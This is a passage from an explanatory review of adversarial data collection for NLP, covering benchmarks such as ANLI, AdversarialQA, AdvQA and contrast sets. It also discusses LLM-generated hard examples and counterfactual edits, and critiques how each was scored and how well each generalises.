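|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 47.0 | 53.15 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 60.5 | 64.09 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 50.38 |
| Phi-4 | 61.5 | 63.85 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.5 | 51.93 |
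| Gemma 3 27B | 60.0 | 66.84 |

Without examples, the smaller and larger models in each family differ by 13 to 16 points, while the three larger models are within 1.5 points of one another. Round 3 scores therefore distinguish small models from medium-sized ones, but hardly distinguish between medium-sized models.

The later rounds have also remained harder than the earlier ones. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, fine-tuned a small Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters. They replaced the sentences with lists of simple relations extracted from them, such as "girl IsA child", so that a person could trace each answer to particular facts. The model scored about 58% on round 1, 48.0% on round 2 and 44.9% on round 3. The same model scored 9 to 14 points higher with ordinary text.

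On rounds 2 and 3, the version without text roughly matched RoBERTa's 2019 results. Those results are a weak baseline, since the RoBERTa given only hypotheses came within three points of them. Boufouss and colleagues attribute the gap between their two versions to details such as dates, comparisons and embedded clauses, which ANLI's writers relied on and which the extracted relations tend to omit.

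The scores show that ANLI can still measure progress among open models of up to about 30 billion parameters. None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026, so they can't show whether those models have already reached the highest score the labels allow.

### Language models as writers and verifiers

ANLI was slow to collect, with each verified example in round 2 taking nearly six minutes on average. *VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used language models in place of both the writers and the verifiers.

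VAULT takes a premise and a label from SNLI and retrieves similar examples with each of the three labels. It gives these examples to Llama 4 Scout, which writes a new hypothesis for the chosen label. The target model, a small RoBERTa trained on SNLI, then classifies the pair. If the target model gets it right, VAULT throws the hypothesis away. Otherwise three judges (Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B) label the pair, and VAULT keeps it only if all three agree with the intended label. The target model then trains on a mixture of the old and new data, and the cycle repeats.

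In ANLI, a human writer saw the model's answer and revised the hypothesis. VAULT instead has Llama generate many candidates without access to the target model's answer, and keeps only some of them. Llama generated about 30,000 candidates with each of two methods of retrieving examples, and VAULT kept 6,637 from one and 5,991 from the other.

The judges often disagreed. In one comparison, Gemma alone accepted 16,147 examples, and requiring agreement from the other two judges cut this to 6,438. Some of the rejected examples were surely mislabelled, but the rule also removes correctly labelled examples that any one judge gets wrong. In the tests by Perez and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B and Phi-4 scored only about 60 on the human-written examples in round 3. Such judges would reject many of the examples that made ANLI difficult. With no person checking the labels, they would also accept a wrong one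 whenever all three made the same mistake.

Llama's hypotheses differ from people's in style as well. They average 16 or 17 words, compared with 11 in ANLI, and often contain "could" and "would". If those words appear mostly with one label, they are a new annotation artifact, which a hypothesis-only model would quickly detect.

Kazoom and colleagues report that retraining raised the target model's accuracy from 88.48% to 92.60% on SNLI, from 54.67% to 71.99% on MultiNLI and from 75.04% to 80.95% on ANLI. Without the judges that checked the labels, accuracy on ANLI still rose to 78.91%, about two thirds of the full gain.

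The ANLI scores are hard to believe, however. VAULT's small RoBERTa, trained only on SNLI, scored 75.04% before retraining. Nie and colleagues' larger RoBERTa averaged 53.7% after training on all three rounds, and Madaan and colleagues could not get above 70% on round 3 with a 405-billion-parameter model. VAULT's model also scored 20 points higher on ANLI than on MultiNLI, although ANLI is meant to be harder. Kazoom and colleagues may have tested on an unusual selection of examples, or the scoring may contain an error. Either way, the gain of 5.91 points may not carry over to the standard test sets.

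### Learning which failures to collect

ANLI's writers also decided what to attack. They weren't told to use fewer numbers or more negation, and they could drop a trick when it stopped working. In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added a contextual bandit to make a similar choice. This algorithm repeatedly chooses among options, using information about each one, and adjusts its choices based on the resulting rewards.

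The early steps are the same as in VAULT. The system then sorts the validated failures into clusters of similar examples, which might correspond to trouble with negation or numbers. For each cluster, the bandit receives statistics such as its size, how badly the target model does on it and how new it is. It chooses some clusters, the target model trains on examples from them, and the bandit receives a reward:

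reward = gain on hard examples − *a* × loss on ordinary examples − *b* × share of the data budget used

The weights *a* and *b* set how much forgetting and extra data count against the gain. All the chosen clusters get the same reward, because retraining the model for each one would take too much compute. A useless cluster can therefore get a high reward because it was chosen with a useful one, and the bandit needs several rounds to distinguish them.

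Kazoom and colleagues compared the bandit with simpler ways of choosing examples. Accuracy on ANLI was 80.95% with the bandit, 76.50% with randomly chosen clusters, 78.45% with the clusters on which the model did worst, and 78.20% when the system chose individual examples without clustering.

But VAULT had also achieved 80.95% a year earlier, without clusters or a bandit. The main NLI results in the two papers, including those for SNLI and MultiNLI, are identical to two decimal places. If choosing without clusters loses almost three points, VAULT should have scored lower. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that the bandit improves on VAULT.

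The 2026 paper does have new results on FEVER. A large RoBERTa trained with the method reached a FEVER score of 79.86% on the test set, compared with 77.70% for the best earlier system in the comparison. That system used a different underlying model, so choosing failures well may not account for all of the two-point difference.

The bandit is also more limited than the writers were, because it can only choose among failures that Llama has already produced, whereas a person can think of new ways to fool a model.

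## Writing questions that question-answering systems get wrong

An NLI model chooses from three labels, so a writer can steer it towards only two wrong answers. A question-answering system can return any span of a passage, or any of thousands of names, which gives the writer many more options. The organisers also have to decide how far a system's answer may differ from the writer's before it counts as wrong.

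Three projects between 2018 and 2022 asked people to write questions from scratch that question-answering systems would get wrong, with a model in the loop. Unlike a 2021 experiment, none of them randomly assigned writers to work with or without a target model, so they can't show how much of the questions' difficulty came from the model's feedback.

### Quiz questions and the words behind a guess

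Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, recruited writers from Quizbowl, a quiz competition for schools and universities. A moderator reads a paragraph-long question aloud, and players may interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The clues start obscure and become easier. A question about *Madama Butterfly*, for example, opens with the aria "Un Bel Di" and names Puccini only at the end. That order works for people, few of whom know every song in every opera, but a computer that has stored the aria's title can answer from the first clue.

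Writers tried to write questions that one of two systems would get wrong. One was a search engine that matches the words of a question against stored text. The other was a recurrent neural network, which processes the question word by word and chooses from a fixed list of answers.

While typing, writers saw the target's five best guesses and the point in the question at which it first got the answer right. The screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the guess. For the neural network, a word's importance was:

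importance = v · ∂f/∂v

Here f is the network's output for its guess, and v is the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. The product estimates how much f would fall if v were set to zero, which has roughly the same effect as deleting the word.

Wallace and colleagues illustrate the process with a question about Brahms. The first draft names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed Brahms the pieces on which he based his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The system answers correctly, and the writer notices that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page. The writer replaces the name with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and the system guesses Chopin instead. When the title of the *Variations* gives the answer away again, the writer translates it into German.

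Writers tried to make the system answer wrongly or as late as possible, but they could still submit a question if none of their edits worked. In all, 115 people wrote 1,213 questions, 807 against the search engine and 406 against the neural network.

To check whether the new questions were simply harder for everyone, Wallace and colleagues had Quizbowl players answer 60 of them, mixed with 60 from a national high-school championship. The players got 89.7% of the new questions right and 84.2% of the championship questions, a difference that could be due to chance. They also interrupted the new questions earlier, with 42% of the question still to come, compared with 28% for the championship questions.

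The systems did much worse on the new questions. One simple neural network's accuracy fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on those written against the search engine, although nobody had targeted that network. The best Quizbowl system of the time had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions in 2017. On 40 questions written against the search engine, a comparable team beat it 300–30.

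Questions written against the search engine were hard for all the systems, but questions written against the neural network hardly affected the search engine. The names in the questions may explain the difference. In ordinary test questions, 46% of the names also appeared in training questions with the same answer, compared with 35% in questions written against the search engine and 44% in those written against the network. Writers apparently beat the search engine by removing familiar names, which the other systems also relied on. They could beat the network by rephrasing or by adding an unfamiliar clue, while leaving enough familiar names for the search engine to find the answer.

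In a sample of 100 questions, 38 paraphrased a known clue and 25 needed several steps of reasoning. One of the multi-step questions asked for the man honoured by the building where the "I Have a Dream" speech took place. The model answered Martin Luther King Jr. instead of Abraham Lincoln. Another 26 questions contained clues that the systems had never encountered. Failures on those questions show missing knowledge, so they are weak evidence of how well a system handles language.

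### Questions on a passage, against three models

Quizbowl writers are scarce. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) instead used crowd workers, who wrote questions about passages from SQuAD and so needed no specialist knowledge. The resulting dataset is usually called AdversarialQA.

A worker read a passage, typed a question and highlighted the answer. The target model then answered the question. If its answer was close enough to the worker's, the question failed and the worker tried again. On-screen instructions advised workers to avoid words from the passage, but unlike the Quizbowl interface, this one didn't highlight the words behind the model's answer. Workers earned two dollars a session for up to five successful questions.

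Bartolo and colleagues ran the exercise three times, each time against a stronger model trained on SQuAD. The targets were BiDAF, which predates large pretrained language models, and then BERT and RoBERTa, the two models that ANLI's writers attacked. Each run produced 10,000 questions for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing.

Three other people answered each question in the development and test sets, and Bartolo and colleagues kept the question if at least one of those answers matched the writer's. They checked the training questions less strictly, reviewing a sample of each worker's output and discarding all the work of anyone who fell below 80%.

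| Target model | Its F1 on SQuAD | Questions that beat it, before validation | Share of those confirmed | Estimated fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5% | 59.4% | 88.0% | 52% |
| BERT | 90.3% | 47.1% | 85.4% | 40% |
| RoBERTa | 93.6% | 44.0% | 82.6% | 36% |

The last column is the product of the two before it and assumes that training questions would have passed the check at the same rate. Even the lowest estimate is four times the fooling rate in ANLI's later rounds, which also used RoBERTa. Part of the gap may come from the task, since an answer span can be wrong in many ways. The check was also easier to pass, because a question was kept even if two of three people disagreed with the writer. ANLI discarded or relabelled such examples.

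### When a different answer counts as wrong

Bartolo and colleagues compared answers by word overlap. This is the F1 score again, with precision as the share of the model's words that also appear in the writer's answer, and recall as the share of the writer's words that the model included. It simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in model's answer + words in writer's answer)

The model wins if its score is above 40%. If the writer marks "New York" and the model returns "New York City", the score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 80%, so the model still wins despite the extra word.

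A longer answer can fail even when it is correct. Suppose a passage describes rain as a product of "condensation of atmospheric water vapour". The writer asks which process produces rain and marks the single word "condensation". The model returns all five words. One word is shared, so:

F1 = 2 × 1 / (5 + 1) = 33%

The writer gets credit for beating the model even though the model answered correctly. When the marked answer is one word long, any model answer of four or more words fails, because it scores at most 2 / (4 + 1), or 40%, and the rule requires more than 40%. Short answers were likely because the instructions told workers to mark the shortest span that answered the question. Validation would not catch the mistake, because the three validators' answers were compared with the writer's. A validator who also answered "condensation" would confirm the question as a genuine model failure.

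### From weak target models to strong ones

If questions written against a weak model only exploited faults specific to that model, a stronger model would answer them as easily as ordinary questions. The next table gives F1 scores for models that Bartolo and colleagues trained on SQuAD alone. The last row shows how closely one randomly chosen validator's answers matched the question writer's.

| | Ordinary SQuAD questions | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
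|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| One person | not measured | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

The questions written against BiDAF were also hard for RoBERTa, a much stronger model, which scored 22 points lower on them than on ordinary questions. But RoBERTa still scored three times as high on them as BiDAF did. After further training on all three adversarial sets, RoBERTa reached about 74, less than five points below a single person's score. Bartolo and colleagues concluded that sets built against weak models risk becoming outdated.

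Some of the difficulty was specific to one trained copy of the model. By design, the original target gave no exactly correct answers on its own test set. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained the same kind of model on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of examples, it gave exactly correct answers to 12% to 19% of the questions. They suggested using several copies as the target, as ANLI had done from its second round.

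Questions written against the weak model, BiDAF, were also useful for training RoBERTa. After training on 10,000 ordinary questions, RoBERTa scored 22.1 on the set written against it. Training on the same number of questions written against BiDAF raised this to 39.9, nearly the 41.0 it reached with questions written against RoBERTa itself. Its score on ordinary questions fell from 82.8 to 80.0 with the BiDAF questions and to 72.1 with the RoBERTa questions.

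The questions also became less literal. In samples of 100 questions, 57% of those from SQuAD used almost the same words as the part of the passage that answered them, compared with 8% of those written against BiDAF. Writers facing stronger models wrote more questions that required outside knowledge or facts from several sentences.

### A hundred questions against one model

The contest format returned in July 2022 at *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (ACL, 2022). The organisers wanted to learn, among other things, how to motivate people to find weaknesses creatively. In one task, each team wrote 100 questions on supplied passages, trying to make a model answer wrongly. All teams faced the same 2021 model, which had already been trained to withstand adversarial questions and was not updated during the task.

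Teams worked on Dynabench, a website where people write examples and test them against a model. They read a passage, entered a question and its answer, and then saw the model's answer. The 40% rule again decided whether the model had failed. After each failure, the writers explained the question and suggested why the model had got it wrong. Experts later validated the questions, and the team with the highest share of confirmed failures won.

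The winners were a group of linguists and computer scientists from the University of Texas at Austin. Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *longhorns at DADC 2022*, report that the model failed on 62% of their questions, measured before the experts validated them. The team first listed dozens of linguistic and logical difficulties and tested them. The model handled most of them well, and only a few strategies made it fail more than half the time.

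Nonsense questions helped the team find out what the model relied on. Using a passage about the Texas colonist Stephen Austin, they asked who had won a Golden Globe for best actor in 1997, and the model confidently named Austin. It had evidently learned to answer "who" questions with a prominent name, which usually works when a short passage mentions only one or two people. The team therefore looked for passages that named many people and asked about a minor one.

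Dates could mislead the model in a similar way. One passage says that the Grand Ole Opry, a country music show, moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on 13 June 1936. The team asked where the show was held on 13 June 1935. The model answered Dixie Tabernacle, apparently because the day and month matched.

Some published successes are less clear. In a passage about rings of dust around stars, wide belts have a radius of over 50 astronomical units, while narrow belts have a radius of 20 to 30 and "relatively sharp boundaries". The team asked how to classify a belt with a radius of 80 to 90 and relatively sharp boundaries, and counted "narrow belts" as wrong. The radius fits a wide belt, but the passage mentions sharp boundaries only for narrow ones.

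### What the 40% rule missed

Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) found in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* that the scoring rule often gave the model credit for wrong answers. In one example, they asked what the film producer Eric Fellner was working on. The correct answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the model returned only the title of the original film. The four shared words give a score of 2 × 4 / (4 + 7) = 73%, which easily counts as a win for the model.

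The team judged that ten of its 100 questions had fooled the model without getting credit, mainly because of this rule. Two others had received undeserved credit, but only because the team had marked the wrong answer by mistake. The website therefore recorded 47 successes, while the team counted 55. The team reported no case like "condensation", in which a correct longer answer counted as a failure. That is some evidence that such cases are uncommon, although a competing team has less reason to look for errors in its own favour.

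Romero Diaz and colleagues tried to exploit the model's preference for short answers by asking for complete ones. When they asked for the "full location" of a television plot, the model returned "South Pacific Ocean" and left out the mysterious island. Under the overlap formula, this incomplete answer still scores 2 × 3 / (3 + 9) = 50%, so the method works only when the missing part is longer. The team suggested that a language model could help judge the answers or replace the overlap score.

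The two teams disagreed about the value of working together. Kovatchev and colleagues had the impression that larger groups fooled the model more often, because each person had different ideas about its behaviour. Romero Diaz and colleagues added up everyone's working time and got 26 minutes per success for one person working alone, 46 for pairs and 74 for all three together. The group of three produced only five successes, so its figure is very uncertain.

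Trying to beat the model also led writers to use strange language. One question by Romero Diaz and colleagues begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". They thought such questions were unlikely to come up in real use and proposed that annotation websites score how natural a question sounds. Kovatchev and colleagues answered this kind of criticism by arguing that people can understand unusual sentences, so a good system should too. They also pointed out that somebody might well ask an automated assistant a question such as where a show was held on a given date.

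### Scoring a question against people and models

A question that fooled a model in 2018 may be easy for one released in 2024. Any benchmark screened against existing models, including Humanity's Last Exam, can become easier in the same way. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure called AdvScore to track this change. They wanted a question to count as adversarial only if skilled people can answer it and models can't.

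AdvScore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the chance that person or model *i* answers question *j* correctly:

p(i, j) = σ( γ(j) × [ β(i) − θ(j) ] )

Here β is skill, θ is difficulty, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. When skill equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The term γ, discriminability, determines how quickly that chance rises with skill. An ambiguous question should have a γ near zero, because skilled players do no better on it than weak ones.

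The score for a question is then:

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

- μ is the margin, the estimated chance for skilled people minus the estimated chance for skilled models. "Skilled" means above the average of one's own group, and each group is represented by the mean skill of those members.
- δ measures how widely the estimated chances vary among the best people, those at least one standard deviation above the average. It is meant to penalise ambiguous questions.
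- κ is a bonus for questions that separate strong from weak players.

Sung and colleagues define κ through the area under a curve showing how much information a question gives at each level of skill. The height of that curve is γ² × p × (1 − p), and the slope of p is γ × p × (1 − p). As p rises from 0 to 1 the area comes to exactly γ, so for positive γ:

κ = 1 − e^(−γ)

The penalty for ambiguity is weaker than its description suggests. When γ is near zero, every expert's estimated chance is about 50%, so δ is also near zero and the penalty disappears. The question still gets a low score, but only because the margin disappears too.

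Sung and colleagues compared *Trick Me If You Can* with three other sets. FM2 contains claims that people wrote for a fact-checking game, Bamboogle has questions that combine two facts, and AdvQA is the team's own collection.

| Set | Margin μ | Variation δ | Bonus term κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| *Trick Me If You Can* | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
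| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

A negative score means the models had the advantage. AdvQA's margin is about twice that of *Trick Me If You Can*, and the larger bonus widens the lead.

The measure works better for a whole set of questions than for a single one. It scores every question in a set using the same two skill levels, one for people and one for models. As long as γ is positive, the more skilled group has the higher estimated chance of answering correctly, however difficult the question is. The sign of the score therefore can't show which questions people answer and models don't.

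One Bamboogle question, for example, asks for the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered. Although 45% of people and only 17% of models answered correctly, its AdvScore is −0.365. Sung and colleagues present this as a reason to distrust raw success rates. It could equally be a reason to distrust measuring people and models on a single scale of skill, since they may be good at different things.

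A question can also get a positive score when most people answer it wrong. One AdvQA question leads to *To Kill a Mockingbird* through an Eminem song. Only a third of the people answered it correctly, but no model did, and it scored 0.179.

### How AdvQA was written, and the trend to 2024

Five expert trivia writers produced 399 questions for AdvQA in a competition in spring 2023. Like the Quizbowl writers, they saw several systems' answers as they typed, along with the words that had influenced those answers. They also saw the sentences the systems had retrieved from Wikipedia. An editor then removed or corrected poor questions. Eight teams of trivia experts played against models on the rest and could flag any question they found ambiguous. This filtering left 182 questions. Prizes of up to 500 dollars went to the writers whose questions had the highest AdvScores.

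One question asks for the president of the country represented by the second letter of BRICS. GPT-4 answered "Russia" but didn't name its president, Vladimir Putin. Another asks for the play that results from subtracting four from a group to which Barnard and Smith belong. Both are among the Seven Sisters colleges, so the answer is Chekhov's *Three Sisters*. Questions that needed common sense tended to have higher scores.

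The paper's abstract gives 9,347 as the number of human responses behind the comparison, but the main text gives 10,391 for Bamboogle alone, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Some of the gap between AdvQA and Bamboogle may also reflect who took part, since trivia experts supplied many of the answers for AdvQA and crowd workers supplied all of those for Bamboogle.

Sung and colleagues also recalculated the scores for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding models as they came out. *Trick Me If You Can* had the highest score in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. Bamboogle and FM2 have had negative scores since 2022. AdvQA's score declined least and was the highest in 2024. The 2020 scores are weak evidence because they are based on only one system, a program for retrieving passages. AdvQA is also the newest set, so its questions had less time to enter models' training data.

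AdvQA's score of 0.31 is now a historical result, because the newest models in the comparison, including Llama 3 and Command R+, date from 2024 and are far behind today's leading systems. Even at the time, the score measured people against the average of the better models, and the best single model may have done considerably better.

### Questions for teams of people and AI

If people and models have different strengths, a writer can use the same methods to write questions that neither can easily answer alone. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had trivia experts write questions that would be hard for both, but for different reasons. People struggle with exact facts and links between distant subjects, while the models had more trouble with cultural references and indirect clues.

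The questions were for a tournament in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. In one part of the game, an AI could interrupt and answer by itself unless its team had muted it. In the other, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw two AI suggestions with explanations and confidence scores before giving a final answer.

The AI players got between 30% and 80% of the questions right. They used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these figures don't describe the leading models of late 2026. They gave some wrong answers with high confidence. One AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the AI at once.

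Teams of people and AI did better than either alone. In 5.5% of cases, they reached a right answer that neither the people nor the AI had first proposed. But when people and AI disagreed, the AI's confidence was almost useless for telling who was right. People were also easily reassured. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team did not adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

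## Minimal edits made without a target model

Writers for ANLI and AdvQA could watch a model fail and revise their drafts, so some of the difficulty of their examples may come from the model's feedback. Two projects from 2019 and 2020 also had people edit examples, but without a target model. In one, researchers edited test examples to find out whether systems can follow a small change in meaning. In the other, crowd workers edited training examples in the hope of teaching systems which words matter.

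### Contrast sets

A contrast set is a small group of edited versions of one test example. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues produced them for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). The editors were language researchers, mostly the people who had created the dataset, and their edits usually changed the correct answer. They worked without a model in the loop to keep the edits from clustering around one model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes.

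One set comes from NLVR2, in which a system looks at two images and decides whether a sentence about them is true. The original sentence, which is true, describes two chow dogs of similar colour and pose, face to face in one image. Four separate edits each make the sentence false. Three change its wording, so that the dogs become cats, two dogs become three, or their colours become different. The fourth keeps the sentence but replaces an image. A system that only looks for two dogs facing each other would get the original right but miss the change of colour.

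Gardner and colleagues score a system by its consistency, the share of contrast sets in which it gets every member right, including the original. Unlike the share of breaks in the 2017 contest, consistency doesn't improve when a system gets both members of a pair wrong.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspectrum | Does an opinion support or oppose a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
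| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

Scores fell on all ten datasets, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The models date from 2020 or earlier, so these are historical results. Consistency is hard to compare between datasets because it falls as the groups of examples get larger. A system that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would be consistent on 81% of pairs but only 59% of groups of five.

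The result for UD English, a test of grammatical analysis, is the most revealing. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". Change its ending to "with great urgency" and it belongs to "demanded". There are only two plausible answers, so flipping a coin for each sentence would get both members of a pair right 25% of the time. The system managed 17.3%. The share of pairs with exactly one right answer follows from the three scores:

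original + edited − 2 × consistency = 64.7 + 46.0 − 34.6 = 76.1%

In about three quarters of the pairs, the system probably chose the same kind of attachment both times, regardless of what followed "with". It scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark for the same task.

Models might score lower on the edited examples because those examples are harder. To check, Gardner and colleagues took the test themselves on four datasets, and nobody answered their own edits. On IMDb, their score fell by 0.4 points, while the model's fell by 9.6. On Quoref, which asks what a phrase refers to, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so part of the model's drop there may come from harder or less clear questions.

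The edits can also help locate a weakness. On DROP, the model scored 67.5 on questions with an extra reasoning step but only 47.3 on those where the editors had changed the order of events. A high score is less informative because, as Gardner and colleagues point out, editors write only a few of the possible changes. A contrast set can therefore show that a system is wrong near an example but can't confirm that it is right.

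### Editing the training data

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to edit film reviews so that the opposite label applied. Workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another changed the description of an underground world from fantastic to "supposed to be fantastic", much like the Utrecht team's use of "could have been" in 2017.

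A review can usually be minimally edited in more than one way. Two workers edited each review, and on average only about a quarter of the positions that either worker changed were changed by both. For the longest reviews, the overlap was 16%.

Counterfactually augmented data combines the original texts with their edited copies. A classifier trained only on the originals may learn to treat "horror" as negative because the horror films in them mostly got bad reviews. A worker who makes a horror review positive has no reason to remove the word "horror", so in the combined data it appears equally often with both labels and stops being a useful clue. The worker would probably have to remove "terrible", so that word remains a useful clue.

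The table compares the accuracy of a support vector machine (SVM) and BERT on original and edited test reviews. The SVM here is a simple classifier that adds up weights for individual words.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
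| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

When trained only on original reviews, the SVM did no better than chance on edited ones, and when trained only on edited reviews, it did little better on originals. BERT's accuracy dropped far less, perhaps because it had already learned from a great deal of other text. After training on a mixture of the two, both models did well on both kinds of review, though they scored one or two points lower on the originals than when trained on the same number of reviews, all unedited.

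Edited reviews have distinctive wording patterns, so text that no worker edited makes a better test. Kaushik and colleagues tested five classifiers on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, classifiers did better when trained on a mixture of original and edited reviews than on the same amount of original data. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points.

For NLI, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis of pairs from SNLI. In one pair, the premise "A woman is cutting something with scissors" entails "A woman uses a tool". A worker changed "cutting something with scissors" to "reading something about scissors" and labelled the new pair a contradiction, though a strict reader might choose neutral because the woman could also be holding a tool.

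BERT, trained on 500,000 ordinary SNLI pairs, scored 90.4% on other ordinary pairs but only 54.3% on pairs whose premises workers had edited. Annotation artifacts explain much of the gap. The edits change the label but not the hypothesis, so any clue in the hypothesis's wording still points to the old, wrong label. A network given only the hypotheses scored 69.0% on the original pairs and 15.4% on the edited ones, far below chance.

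BERT trained on 8,300 pairs that included edits scored 64.6% on edited premises and 73.5% on ordinary pairs. When trained on the same number of unedited pairs, it scored 44.6% and 77.8%. The edits made the model rely more on the premise, but these tests cover only SNLI and edits made by the same procedure.

### No gain on other NLI data

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained separate RoBERTa models on the same 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on just the 1,700 originals that the workers had edited. They tested each model on a different dataset, MultiNLI.

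Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but adding ordinary pairs helped just as much. This may be partly because the edited set had less varied wording. It contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set, because an edited pair repeats most of its original.

One test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the label. On this test, the model trained with edits did worse than the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang, Liu and Bowman suspected that the edits had strengthened the association between negation and contradiction.

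Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, confirmed that suspicion. Workers still tended to use "not" when there was no target model, and among hypotheses with a negation, the share labelled as contradictions was higher in the edited data than in the originals. On MultiNLI pairs where a negated hypothesis was not a contradiction, a model trained with edits scored 55.7%, while one trained on the same amount of plain SNLI scored 63.3%.

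### The words nobody edited

Joshi and He also offered a more general explanation. Suppose the premise says that a woman's two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis says that two children are eating something. A worker changes "eating" to "drinking" to make a contradiction. The other words in the hypothesis, including "two", now appear with both labels. But changing "two" to "three" would also make the hypothesis false. For the same reason that a classifier learned to ignore "horror", it can learn from this edit to ignore the number of children.

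The analysis uses a linear model with two groups of features. Robust features keep the same relation to the label everywhere, while spurious ones lose it in new data. The model learns to ignore the spurious features if workers edit every robust one, but if they edit only some, it also ignores the robust features they left unchanged.

Let *a* be the edited features' share of the robust signal, measured by squared strength. Joshi and He state that partial editing does worse than no editing when *a* is below about 0.77. Their stated assumptions seem to give a lower threshold. When each group has a total strength of 1 and all the noise has unit variance, the errors relative to the ideal model are:

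error without edits = 1/6

error with partial edits = (1 − a) / (2 × (1 + a))

These are equal at *a* = 0.5, so the published threshold may contain an error. Either value still supports the conclusion that editing too few of the relevant features can do more harm than good.

Joshi and He then sorted real edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 SNLI pairs and their 700 edited versions, and the baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

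| Training data | Tested on inserted words | Tested on replaced words | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Edits that insert words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Edits that replace words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Training on one kind of edit improved performance on that kind and hurt it on the other two. Spreading 1,400 examples over more types of edit improved accuracy on MultiNLI, as the theory predicts. But collecting more edits didn't keep adding variety. The edited data outperformed plain SNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples.

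The benefit also depended on the model. On MultiNLI, training on the edits raised BERT's score from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is within the variation between runs, while the stronger RoBERTa fell from 73.8% to 70.0%. A model that has already learned from more text probably gains less from seeing that one word matters, and it can still do worse by learning to ignore other words.

### What defenders of editing found

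One defence rests on cost. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, argued that a fair comparison gives both methods the same budget, not the same number of examples. Let *r* be the cost of an edited question divided by the cost of a new one. If each original question belongs to a cluster of *c* questions, including itself, then:

budget = number of clusters × [1 + (c − 1) × r]

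Suppose a budget covers 1,500 new questions. If an edit costs a third as much as a new question (*r* = 1/3) and each cluster contains four questions (*c* = 4), a cluster costs as much as two new questions, so the same budget buys 750 clusters, or 3,000 questions. In the BoolQ experiments, editing gave better results for the same money when an edit cost no more than about 60% as much as a new question. When edits and new questions cost the same, the two methods performed about equally well.

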